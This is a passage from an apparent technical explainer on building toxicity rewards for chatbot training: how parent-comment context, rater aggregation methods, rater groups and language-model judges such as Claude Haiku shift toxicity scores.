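Pavlopoulos and colleagues used their 20,000 comments to test whether classifiers improve when given the parent comment. They tried several designs, including versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers adapt for classification. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. BERT scored 75.9% with the comment alone and 73.3% to 74.6% in versions that also received the parent. Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when the researchers put the parent in front of the comment, but the gain was not statistically significant.

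Only 1.5% of the comments rated in context were toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic comments. The standard errors were as high as 3.9 percentage points. An experiment this small could have missed a useful improvement, and the researchers attribute their result to the small number of comments for which context matters.

Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's failures on comments that need context when those comments are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments can't be judged without their parent comment. Two classifiers are each right on 90% of the other 950. On the 50, the first is right 20% of the time, because it sees only the comment's text, and the second is right 80% of the time. Their overall accuracies are 86.5% and 89.5%, a difference of three points.

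Xenos and colleagues saw this when they sorted their comments by how far the toxic share had moved. Across all 10,000 comments, giving Perspective the parent did not visibly change its average error. On comments whose share had moved by at least 0.2, it clearly reduced the error. Even with the parent, the error was larger on comments that were more sensitive to context, probably because Perspective was trained on ratings from people who had not seen the parent.

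Anuchitanukul and colleagues found the same contrast in a Reddit dataset whose raters had noted when they needed context to recognise abuse. Over the whole test set, a classifier that read the thread scored an F1 of 0.525, against 0.511 for one that read only the comment. On the abusive comments that needed context, the scores were 0.681 and 0.562, which means the classifier that read the thread caught about 52% of them and the other caught about 39%. They also tested Perspective, using only the text of each tweet, on the tweets that raters had labelled abusive without the thread but harmless with it. It flagged 97% of them, matching the judgement of the raters who hadn't seen the thread.

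A developer can collect more of these comments without rating everything twice. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the comment alone, how much its toxic share would change in context. Of the 250 comments it ranked highest, 39.6% turned out to be sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones. (They counted a comment as sensitive if its share moved by more than the combined standard errors of the two groups, which is a low bar and explains why the random figure is so high.)

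### Agreement with an offensive statement

Only a small minority of comments in an online collection depend on context. A chatbot's output, however, is always a reply, and the same short sentence can be a reply to almost anything. "Yes, I agree" is harmless on its own or after praise for the weather, but after a statement built around a slur, it endorses the slur. A classifier that reads only the reply has to give it the same score after either statement, and the reward will be close to 1 both times.

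In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied such replies in 2,000 Reddit threads. They added replies by two language models from 2020, DialoGPT and GPT-3, to the end of each thread. Five crowd workers read each thread and said which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the earlier ones. A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five said so.

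Human replies agreed with offensive comments 42% of the time and with inoffensive ones 13% of the time. The researchers suggest that people who disagree with an offensive comment mostly stay silent. Models trained on Reddit threads learn from the replies that people did write, and both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Neither model had been trained on human preferences, as chatbots now are. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, though such replies are still as hard to score.

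The workers rated a Reddit reply as offensive 90.7% of the time when it agreed with an offensive comment. Many of these replies were also insulting in themselves, so the figure doesn't show that agreement alone made them offensive. Two-thirds of all the offensive human replies contained profanity.

DialoGPT is a better guide to what a reward might miss. Its developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which reduced the number of offensive replies it produced (179, against 389 for GPT-3). Only 3% of those replies contained profanity, against 40% for GPT-3, so almost all of them were offensive for some other reason, including agreement with an offensive comment. A text-only toxicity reward would push a model in a similar direction, because it detects swear words most easily.

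We can't tell from this study's classifiers how much seeing the thread helps. One based on BERT, which saw each comment alone, scored an F1 of 0.610 on replies, and one based on DialoGPT, which saw the thread, scored 0.674. But DialoGPT's advantage was even larger for the first comment in a thread (0.737 against 0.598), where there is no earlier comment to read. Most of the difference probably comes from DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit, as the researchers suggest.

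### Quotation and counter-speech

Scoring a reply alone can also punish a model for responding well. Replies that challenge or condemn hate, which researchers call counter-speech, often contain harsh words, and some repeat the words they object to. In one comment from Xenos and colleagues, the writer asks another commenter whether they are "just revealing your innate bigotry and racism". That commenter had claimed that certain people ruined the environment in their own country and are now coming to do the same here. Of the people who saw the reply alone, 70% called it toxic, but nobody who had read the parent comment did. If the reward is one minus the share of people who call the reply toxic, it is 0.3 without the parent comment and 1 with it.

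Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens in 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments, many of which they found by searching for hateful words. One group of raters saw the parent comment and the reply, and another saw only the reply. Each row of the table covers the replies to which the first group gave the same label, and shows how the second group labelled them.

| Label with the parent shown | Hate alone | Counter-speech alone | Neutral alone |
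|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-speech | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

Without the parent, nearly one in five counter-speech replies looks like hate, and 43% of hateful replies look neutral or like counter-speech. For example, "You're a sick person" looks hateful on its own, but in the thread it answers an obscene insult. The paper's discussion interprets these figures the other way round, as if the rows were the labels given without the parent.

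About 38% of labels changed across all the pairs, which is a lot but less than the "most comments" stated in the paper's abstract. Some labels changed by chance, because the two groups contained different people. The researchers had also discarded the ratings of the workers who agreed least with the others until alpha reached 0.6, which can remove sincere dissenters. Still, 38% is so far above the 5% in the Wikipedia and Civil Comments studies that the choice of comments must explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues also found that classifiers did significantly better when given the parent, so the benefit of context is large enough to measure in a collection where context often matters.

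Pure quotation is rarer in these studies. Anuchitanukul and colleagues sorted a sample of 250 changed labels by cause, and only 1% involved someone repeating another person's words. But tweets are a poor guide to chatbots, which often restate a request before answering or refusing it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give an example closer to this kind of restatement. An editor conceded that people might read something unintended into the flame on a gay pride emblem, and someone asked whether this meant "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Raters who saw only the question called it toxic, while those who also saw the editor's comment recognized it as a request for clarification.

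### Scoring the reply alone or together with the prompt

A developer who wants the reward to take the conversation into account can score the prompt and reply as one text, or train a classifier that receives them separately and predicts how raters would judge the reply after reading the prompt. Suppose a user writes a hateful sentence containing a slur. One reply is "Yes, I agree." Another quotes the slur and says that nobody should call people that. The table gives invented but plausible scores, with the reward in brackets.

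| What the classifier scores | "Yes, I agree" | Quotes the slur and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | 0.02 (0.98) | 0.70 (0.30) |
| Prompt and reply as one text | 0.93 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.05) |
| Reply, judged in the light of the prompt | 0.90 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.90) |

Only the last method rewards the objection. Scoring the reply alone strongly favours agreement. Scoring the joined text brings both rewards close to zero, because an ordinary toxicity classifier treats all its input as one person's comment, which here contains a hateful sentence whatever the model writes. The model therefore gets a low reward for the user's words and almost no information about which reply was better.

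Joining the texts also causes practical problems. With Perspective's 501-character limit, a long prompt would cut off the whole reply, so every possible reply would earn the same reward. Anuchitanukul and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with one of their Reddit datasets. A BERT classifier scored 0.803 when it read only the comment and 0.669 when it read the comment joined to its thread, partly because the combined text was often too long and its end was cut off. A version that processed the comment and the thread separately scored 0.811.

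A classifier can learn to judge a reply in light of its prompt only if the raters who labelled its training data read the prompt. If they saw only the reply, the classifier can't learn from their labels that "Yes, I agree" can be toxic. Raters must also be told that the rating applies to the reply, or the labels will mix the toxicity of the reply with that of the prompt, as they did for Madhyastha and colleagues. The training set also needs many prompts with several replies each, some agreeing and some objecting. Otherwise the classifier can do well by learning that replies to hateful prompts are usually toxic, which would penalise objections along with agreement. Comments from real threads encourage that shortcut. Using data from Xenos and colleagues, Yue and Vance calculate that replies to toxic comments were 3.36 times as likely to be toxic as replies to civil ones when raters saw the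 parent comment, and 2.48 times as likely when they didn't.

Language models can read long prompts, which could make them useful for getting such ratings, but the models that Yue and Vance tested changed their ratings in the opposite direction from people when shown the parent. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of safety, including some built for that purpose. The models could learn from new information in the prompt, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context conflicted with their existing judgments of what was safe or unsafe. Context changes the right verdict on "Yes, I agree" when it follows a slur, and on a slur quoted in order to reject it.

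## Combining ratings into a training target

A developer can train the classifier on each rating separately, on the share of raters who called the text toxic, or on the majority label. The first two methods train the classifier toward the same score, while the third trains it toward a different one.

### Where the score settles

Suppose 42% of raters call a comment toxic, and the classifier trains on their ratings one at a time, with 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. The program converts the classifier's raw output into a score p. Under the cross-entropy loss described earlier, a toxic rating pushes the raw output up in proportion to 1 − p, and a non-toxic rating pushes it down in proportion to p. At a score of 0.30, the upward pushes average 0.42 × 0.70 ≈ 0.29 and the downward pushes average 0.58 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17, so the score rises. At 0.42 the two averages are equal, so the score stays there.

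The same holds for any toxic share s. The average loss over all the ratings has slope (p − s) / [p(1 − p)]. This slope is negative when p is below s and positive when p is above s, so the loss is lowest at p = s.

This average loss equals the loss for a single label of s, so training on toxic shares aims at the same score. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this for any number of categories and tests it on photographs that were each sorted by about 50 people. Training on one randomly drawn answer per photograph in each pass through the data gave nearly the same results as training on the full spread of answers. However, a comment with 100 ratings counts 100 times if the developer uses single ratings and once if the developer uses shares. This matters in a dataset like Civil Comments, where most comments have four ratings and a few have many more.

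The classifier sees only the text. It doesn't know who gave a rating or what that person had read beforehand, so its best score averages over both:

expected rating = sum over raters and contexts of (how often that rater and context occur together) × (chance that the rater then says "toxic")

If raters saw the parent comment but the classifier doesn't, the training target for a text is its average rating across all the parent comments it had in the dataset. Suppose "Yes, I agree" followed a harmless statement in 95% of threads, where 1% of raters called it toxic, and followed a slur in the other 5%, where 90% of raters called it toxic. The best score is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.05, and the classifier gives that score even when the reply follows a slur.

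If raters saw no context, their average rating combines judgments about the different contexts they imagined. Suppose 70% of raters read "Keep the hell out" as an order to leave, and 90% of them call it toxic. The other 30% suspect a harmless explanation, and 10% of them call it toxic. The average score is 0.66, which makes the comment look moderately contested, even though 90% of the raters in each group agree with each other.

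*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unseen influences hidden context and studies them in reward models that learn from comparisons, where raters pick the better of two replies instead of rating one. These models still average over raters and contexts, but they do so using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often it wins against the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the same rule for a model with unlimited comparisons and enough flexibility to fit them. Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. If 80% of raters find reply X very slightly milder than reply Y, and 20% find X far worse, X wins 80% of the time and gets the higher reward.

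### Two groups and one sentence

Suppose a rater pool consists of two groups. Group A makes up 80% of it and calls a certain sentence toxic 30% of the time. Group B makes up the other 20% and does so 90% of the time. The expected toxic share is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42

A classifier trained on single ratings or toxic shares therefore learns to score such sentences 0.42, for a reward of 0.58.

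Majority labels produce a different target. If five randomly drawn raters judge each sentence, at least three will say "toxic" about 35% of the time. Across many similar sentences, about 35% get a label of 1 and the rest get 0, so the best score for each is about 0.35.

Recruiting equal numbers from both groups raises the expected share to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60, and a majority of a five-person panel then calls the sentence toxic 68% of the time. The most likely majority label changes from "not toxic" to "toxic", even though neither group rates the sentence differently than before.

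The score learned from majority labels also depends on how many raters sat on each panel, which has nothing to do with the sentence.

| Raters per comment | "Toxic" votes needed | Score with 20% from group B | Score with 50% from group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

With four raters and a cut-off of one half, as in Yue and Vance's treatment of Civil Comments, a tie counts as toxic. A sentence that most of the pool accepts can therefore get a toxic label more often than not. Larger panels push the probability of a toxic label towards 0 or 1. In the limit, the label shows only whether more than half of the pool finds the sentence toxic.

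Majority labels also nearly eliminate a small minority's effect on the reward. If only a tenth of the pool finds a sentence toxic, its toxic share is 0.10, which gives a reward of 0.90. But a panel of five labels it toxic by majority less than 1% of the time, so the reward from majority labels is 0.99, almost the same as for a sentence that nobody finds toxic. When the pool is almost evenly split, majority labels from a panel of five instead nearly double any small difference in toxic share.

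*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a classifier trained on separate ratings still reflects the largest group's view, because this minimizes its errors. This is true of the yes-or-no verdict that a moderation system derives from the score. A sentence that scores 0.42 passes because its score is below one half. But the score itself still reflects group B's objections, in proportion to B's share of the ratings, and a reward that uses the score directly preserves them. Rounding the score before using it as a reward removes them.

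### Shares against majority labels in practice

These are the best possible scores, and a real classifier only approximates them. Wulczyn and colleagues trained four pairs of classifiers on their Wikipedia ratings, each pair identical except for the labels. In their best pair, the scores of the classifier trained on shares had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual shares, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on majority labels. This gap is unsurprising, since only the first was trained to predict shares. In all four pairs, the classifier trained on shares was also slightly better at predicting the majority label. In the best pair, its chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless comment was 96.6%, compared with 95.9% for the one trained on majority labels.

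A likely reason is that a majority label doesn't record how close the vote was. A comment that no raters called toxic and one that 40% called toxic both get a 0, so the classifier has to learn from other examples that the second is closer to being toxic.

Later comparisons mostly agree. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on three datasets covering logical inference, politeness and hard-to-recognise photographs. Training on the full spread of answers matched or beat the accuracy of training on majority labels, and it brought predictions closer to how people had answered. According to the abstract, the gap between predictions and answers shrank by 32% on average, but the paper's table gives 13%, 16% and 32% for the three datasets, an average of about 20%. For politeness, which is closest to toxicity, the gap shrank by 16%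 while accuracy stayed at 52%. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), a larger study from 2025 found that training on shares or on separate ratings did better than more complicated ways of preserving disagreement.

Majority labels can also make a classifier more certain than the theory predicts. In the two-group example the best score is 0.35, but a large model can memorise the label that each training sentence happened to get. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, saw this in two language models with 8 billion parameters. One task was to recognise offensive posts, each rated by five people. After training on majority labels, the models put many posts near 0 or 1 even when raters had split. The share of raters calling a post offensive, as implied by the model's stated confidence,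 was off by an average of 20 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. Lu and colleagues then trained the models to explain what people might disagree about and rewarded them for matching the real share. The average errors fell to 16 and 17 points, and accuracy rose slightly. Shares from five raters are rough estimates, so some of the remaining error comes from the labels.

### One output per rater

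The share of raters who labeled a text toxic doesn't show which raters objected, so a developer who wants to change the mix of raters later has to keep the raters' answers separate during training.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) trains one classifier with a separate output for every rater. BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each rater converts that same list into the rater's predicted answer. When the classifier trains on a post, only the outputs for people who rated it produce an error, so the other raters' layers don't change. BERT is shared and learns from every rating, so each rater's layer benefits from posts that rater never saw.

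They tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled for hate speech, about three to a post. To compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, they took a majority vote of the design's 18 outputs. This predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, against 57.3 for the ordinary classifier, and the design took only about 9% longer to train. Part of the gain may come from how readily each classifier flagged posts. The ordinary one flagged more and caught 69% of the hateful posts, but only about half of the posts it flagged were hateful. The per-rater version scored about 60% on both measures.

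The real raters tended to disagree when the 18 predicted answers did, and the spread of those answers predicted the raters' disagreement better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did. A developer could use the spread to make the reward more cautious on contested text, but would have to decide whether that means a lower reward or one closer to the middle.

The per-rater design needs many ratings from each person. The Gab raters had judged about 4,800 posts each. On an emotion dataset with 82 raters, the design did worse than majority labels for four of six emotions, and some of those raters had contributed fewer than 100 ratings. After the researchers dropped everyone with 1,000 ratings or fewer, it did better than majority labels for four of the six, although the ranges overlapped. Crowdsourced toxicity datasets usually have few ratings per person. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues,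 each rater judged about 20 comments.

To address this problem, *Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) learns a short numerical profile of each rater instead of a whole output layer for each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and trains one output per group. It reports better results than majority labels or one output per person.

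A developer who keeps raters' opinions separate throughout training can still lose them when merging the model's outputs. Merging requires a decision about how to combine differing opinions, which majority labels make implicitly. In the two-group example, suppose every A rater has a 30% chance of calling the sentence toxic and every B rater a 90% chance. Averaging the predicted chances gives 0.42. If the developer first converts each output to its most likely answer, every A output becomes 0 and every B output becomes 1, so the average drops to 0.20. A majority vote among those answers gives 0.

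### Seating a jury

Gordon and colleagues at Stanford make that last step an explicit decision. They built their system on the data from Kumar and colleagues, in which each comment has five ratings from 0 to 4. It works like this:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's score for any text. It combines a representation of the text with one of the individual rater and one of the groups to which that rater belongs, much as a film site predicts what a customer will like.
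2. The developer describes a jury, usually of twelve, by saying who should fill each seat: six women and six men, for instance, or four Black jurors.
3. The program draws real raters from the dataset who fit the seats, predicts how each would score the text, and averages the twelve scores.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages, so one unusual jury or a few bad predictions have little effect.

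The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average for individual raters, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives everyone the same score. The gap was widest for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used only each rater's groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual, in line with what Orlikowski and colleagues found later. The test used new comments but no new raters, so the method predicts the ratings of people who have already rated something. A jury can include only groups with enough members in the dataset.

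In the two-group example, a jury of ten A members and two B members gives an average toxic share of 0.40, and a jury with six of each gives 0.60. The program can also search for the smallest change that would reverse a verdict. Here the average passes one half when group B holds five of the twelve seats, so replacing three A members of the first jury with B members would reverse its verdict. Anyone who wants to challenge the verdict can then see that it depends on how many seats each group gets.

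The jury's composition can also depend on the text. In one of the paper's examples, six seats go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". With such rules, the decision depends partly on how the topic is detected.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's mix of raters, which was 74% white, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The juries changed 14% of a standard classifier's verdicts. Some of these changes may come from the new model rather than the new jurors, because the comparison didn't use the same model with the original mix of raters.

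### Rater groups and target groups

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, use a second model to choose the jury. This model predicts which group the text might harm, and the rating model then predicts how raters from that group would score it. The rating model takes as input the text, each rater's answers to a survey about life online, and a description of the rater, such as "a 55-64 year old white female" who is a parent and thinks religion is very important.

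Demographic details alone reduced the error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79 points on the scale from 0 to 4, as did the survey answers alone. Together they reduced it to 0.69. These descriptions may help partly by identifying individual raters, as traits did in Orlikowski's model, because fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one rater. However, actual identification numbers didn't help.

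The only information Gupta and colleagues' 2026 model needs about a rater is the rater's group. The model learns an adjustment for each rater group and one for each target group, and adds them to its representation of the text. When an Asian rater judges a comment about Black people, training updates the "Asian rater" adjustment, the "Black target" adjustment and the shared part of the model. With four rater groups and four target groups, eight adjustments cover all 16 pairings. A separate output for each pairing would be simpler, but some pairings have very little data. With shared adjustments, the model can apply what it learns from common pairings to rare ones.

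The model then combines its predictions as

score = sum over rater groups a of π(a, t) × predicted chance that group a says "toxic"

where t is the group the text targets, and the weights π(a, t) add up to 1 for each target. The weights take no part in training, so a developer can change them afterwards without training anything again. Gupta and colleagues describe several policies, including equal weights for all groups, more weight for the targeted group, and weights that follow a platform's rules or the raters' expertise.

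In their reported tests, all the weight goes to raters from the targeted group. On a hate speech dataset in which people had marked the targets, the model had an average F1 of 0.65 across groups, against 0.55 for a simpler model that adds the rater's group to the text, as a simplified version of Fleisig's does. The share of toxic posts caught also varied less between groups, with a gap of 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest instead of 23. When a program had to guess the targets, F1 fell to 0.59, against 0.49 for the simpler model. Training on every individual rating instead of one consolidated label per group added only about 0.01, so most of the gain came from the model's design. The tests show that the model can predict a targeted group's ratings fairly well, but not that those ratings should determine the label, which Gupta and colleagues call a normative choice.

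### What training could not fix in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tests whether better training can improve results on posts that raters disagree about. It uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about almost half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) were boundary cases, in which the raters split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and none chose "normal".

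The researchers trained three BERT classifiers. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the share of ratings in each category. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a verdict. The table shows how often each classifier matched the majority label and its confidence when it misclassified a boundary case.

| | Majority labels | Shares | One output per rater |
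|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on which raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Posts on which they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Boundary cases | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Disputed posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

No method recovered the accuracy lost on boundary cases, and the per-rater classifier did worst on them. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed before the ratings are combined, by using a graded scale of harm and raters from the communities concerned.

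The accuracy figures are a poor test of methods meant to preserve minority views, because the majority label from three raters still counts as the correct answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, had warned that assuming a single truth affects evaluation as well as training. If 60% of all raters would call each post in a set hate speech and 40% would call it offensive, a classifier that predicted those shares exactly would still match the majority on only 60% of the posts on which three raters split. The classifiers trained on shares and on majority labels were already close to that accuracy. Confidence is more informative, and it moved in the right direction with each method.

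The study is more convincing about why raters differed. Raters highlighted the words behind their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who labeled a boundary case differently, the highlighted words overlapped by at least half. Many raters had evidently noticed the same words but judged their severity differently. The concentration of disagreement at the boundary is weaker evidence of a clash of values than the paper suggests. "Offensive" is the middle of three categories, so raters can disagree about it in both directions, and they would disagree about it more often than about the other two even if their judgments differed only slightly.

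Boundary cases also matter less to a plain toxicity reward than to a hate speech filter. No rater called these posts normal, so if the developer counts both hate speech and offensive language as toxic, all 405 have a toxic share of 1 and the raters' disagreement doesn't affect the target. It does affect the target if the reward punishes hate speech more. Suppose hate speech counts as 1 and offensive language as 0.5. If one of three raters switches from hate speech to offensive language and reverses a two-to-one vote, the majority label falls from 1 to 0.5, while the average falls only from 0.83 to 0.67.

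### Choosing the weights

Researchers can study individual raters and whole distributions of ratings side by side. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for models that learn from disagreement, scores predictions of each separately. Reinforcement learning can't keep the two separate, because each text the language model writes must get one reward. The table applies each method to the same sentence, which group A calls toxic 30% of the time and group B 90%.

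| How the developer combines the opinions | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the whole pool | 0 | 1 |
| Most likely answer of each rater, averaged | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Majority label from panels of five | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Toxic share in the pool | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Equal weight for both groups | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Group B alone, because the sentence is about B | 0.90 | 0.10 |

All six rewards come from the same opinions. Neither the toxic share nor equal weighting of groups is a neutral way to combine them. The toxic share doesn't require anyone to set weights, but it still counts each group in proportion to the ratings it supplied. In the example, those proportions are 80% and 20%, which a recruiting company may have decided without thinking about toxicity. Equal weights depend on how someone divided people into groups. Splitting group A into two halves with the same opinions would reduce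 B's weight from a half to a third.

Instead of averaging, a developer could use the highest toxicity score that any group gives. That protects small groups from being outvoted, but with enough groups, at least one will object to almost anything. Developers who trained a separate language model for each community would still have to combine ratings, because each model needs a reward and members of a community also disagree.

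Changing the weights can change which of two texts a language model learns to prefer. A second sentence, which half of each group finds toxic, earns a reward of 0.50 under any weights. The first sentence earns more, 0.58, at B's original weight of 20%, but less than 0.50 once B's weight passes one third. Gordon and colleagues think the developer is responsible for choosing the weights openly. Gupta and colleagues also want the weights to be public, because someone could just as easily set them to favour people who already have the most influence.

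## Using a language model as the rater

A developer who needs ratings can now get them by sending each text and a question to a language model. Perspective is closing, and human ratings are slow and expensive by comparison. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper of two Anthropic models in their study, rate 1,251,487 news comments. It then rated the 980,520 replies among them again with the parent comment shown. At the three and six cents per answer that Madhyastha and colleagues paid crowd workers, replacing each of the model's ratings with one human rating would have cost about $96,000, and most labels need several human ratings.

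Models are also consistent. When Haiku rated about 60,000 of the comments again in a later batch, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed. But running one model ten times isn't like hiring ten raters, because each run tends to repeat the same mistakes. The consistency lasts only as long as the model stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of texts with a later version of Perspective, and the number rated toxic fell by nearly half. A company can also update a commercial language model without changing its name.

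A model can also read the long threads that crowd workers skip, and a developer can change its instructions by editing the prompt. Yue and Vance's main prompt describes the model as a careful content moderator, lists the four options from Civil Comments with their definitions, and asks for one letter. To get a numeric score instead of a letter, they asked for a rating from 0 to 100 or, with open models, read the probability of the two toxic answers.

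Some open models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are built to take a policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity, and that people keep no better track of prompt versions than of model versions. They want anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity to publish its system prompt and settings.

### The effect of the word "you"

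Yue and Vance compared seven language models' ratings with the majority labels of Civil Comments. Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B rated all 1.25 million comments, and the other five rated a sample of 60,668. The table shows how often raters flagged comments whose majority label is non-toxic, grouped by how many times the comment contains "you" or a related word such as "your".

| Rater | No "you" | Four or more |
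|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The two Claude models flag many comments overall. Haiku labeled 22% of all comments toxic, compared with 7.6% under the majority labels. But even when the researchers limited each of the seven models to flagging as many comments as the crowd had, the models flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Detoxify's ratio is 3.2, so the older classifier has a similar weakness, though it affects far fewer comments.

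People who write "you" may be arguing more, so the researchers changed only the pronouns. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Across 24,116 comments, changing "you" to "they" or "them" lowered Haiku's flag rate by 4.8 percentage points for non-toxic comments with one "you" and by 12.0 points for those with four or more. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless comments raised the rate by about 5 points.

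The pronoun therefore affects the verdict, but those 12 points are less than a third of the 39-point gap in the table. Most of the gap must come from other features of comments that address someone.

The paper's headline result is that rewriting the pronouns removes two-thirds of the error in Haiku's estimate of how toxicity changes as a thread gets deeper. By the majority labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while by Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93 points. Second-person words are also more common deeper in a thread. Among comments that people found non-toxic, they appear in 23% of those that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down.

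Some of the ratings counted as Haiku's errors look correct. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku did, but not after "you" was changed to "they". Many readers would agree with Haiku about the original comment, and most comments had only four raters. Yue and Vance reply that the pattern is just as strong among comments for which no rater recorded any kind of toxicity. But raters can all miss the same insult, so this doesn't settle whether Haiku was wrong. Nobody asked people to rate the rewritten comments either, and an insult may be less likely to drive a reader away when it is about somebody else.

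Changing the prompt didn't reduce the false rise with depth. Telling Haiku that addressing someone as "you" is not in itself toxic increased it, and letting the model reason at length before answering increased it even more. Removing "you" from the question borrowed from the crowd workers made no significant difference, so that wording is probably not the cause.

### When the model sees the parent comment

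Showing Haiku the parent comment increased the discrepancy between its labels and the majority labels among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though the parent comment could have helped it recognise that "you" is just the person being answered. Changing the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the discrepancy among replies where either comment addressed someone, so something besides the pronouns also affected Haiku's labels.

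Showing the parent comment also changed which toxic replies the models caught. Without it, Haiku flagged 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones. With it, Haiku flagged 69% and 73%, and Qwen flagged 17% and 27%. These models apparently rate a toxic reply as milder when it follows a toxic comment, whereas people who see the parent find toxic replies more concentrated under toxic comments. If the same holds for chatbots, a reward based on such a model would be most lenient towards a bad reply when the user has been abusive. However, the labels for this comparison came from people who hadn't seen the parent, so some of the models' changed ratings may be right.

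### Why agreement with people hides the error

Suppose people have labelled 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic, and 300 of the 900 harmless ones contain "you". Two models each catch 80 of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 72 harmless ones. The first flags 8% of harmless comments whether or not they contain "you". The second flags 24% of the harmless comments that contain "you" and none of the others. Both models have a kappa of 0.58, because kappa depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of which comments they fall on. Used as a reward, the first model is noisy, while the second consistently favours text that doesn't address anyone.

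Among the real models, Haiku's ratings from 0 to 100 agreed with the majority labels better than the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26) when both models flagged as many comments as the crowd. But Haiku's ratings wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's answers correctly showed it falling. Yue and Vance prove that even a model with a kappa of 0.9 could produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

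Kappa would still have been a useful warning here. No language model in the study scored above 0.33, while a single human rater scored 0.43.

### What this means for chatbot replies

The evidence is more reassuring for conversations with chatbots, whose replies are what a reward scores. Yue and Vance also asked Haiku the toxicity question about a 2021 collection of dialogues between crowd workers and chatbots. Among turns that people had rated safe, Haiku flagged those with a second-person word 0.2 percentage points less often than those without one. So a developer can't assume that the bias found in news comments will carry over to a reward.

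However, turns with three or more such words were flagged more often than turns with none, and a long reply giving advice can easily contain that many. The collection also mixes the chatbots' turns with the crowd workers', so it isn't a direct test of model replies. If the effect in news comments carried over to model replies, swapping "they" for "you" would raise the chance of a flag by about 5 percentage points, and a reward of one minus that chance would fall by about 0.05. An insult would lower the reward far more, but when all of a model's candidate replies are harmless, a difference of 0.05 could decide which one gets the highest reward.

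### Whose ratings the models resemble

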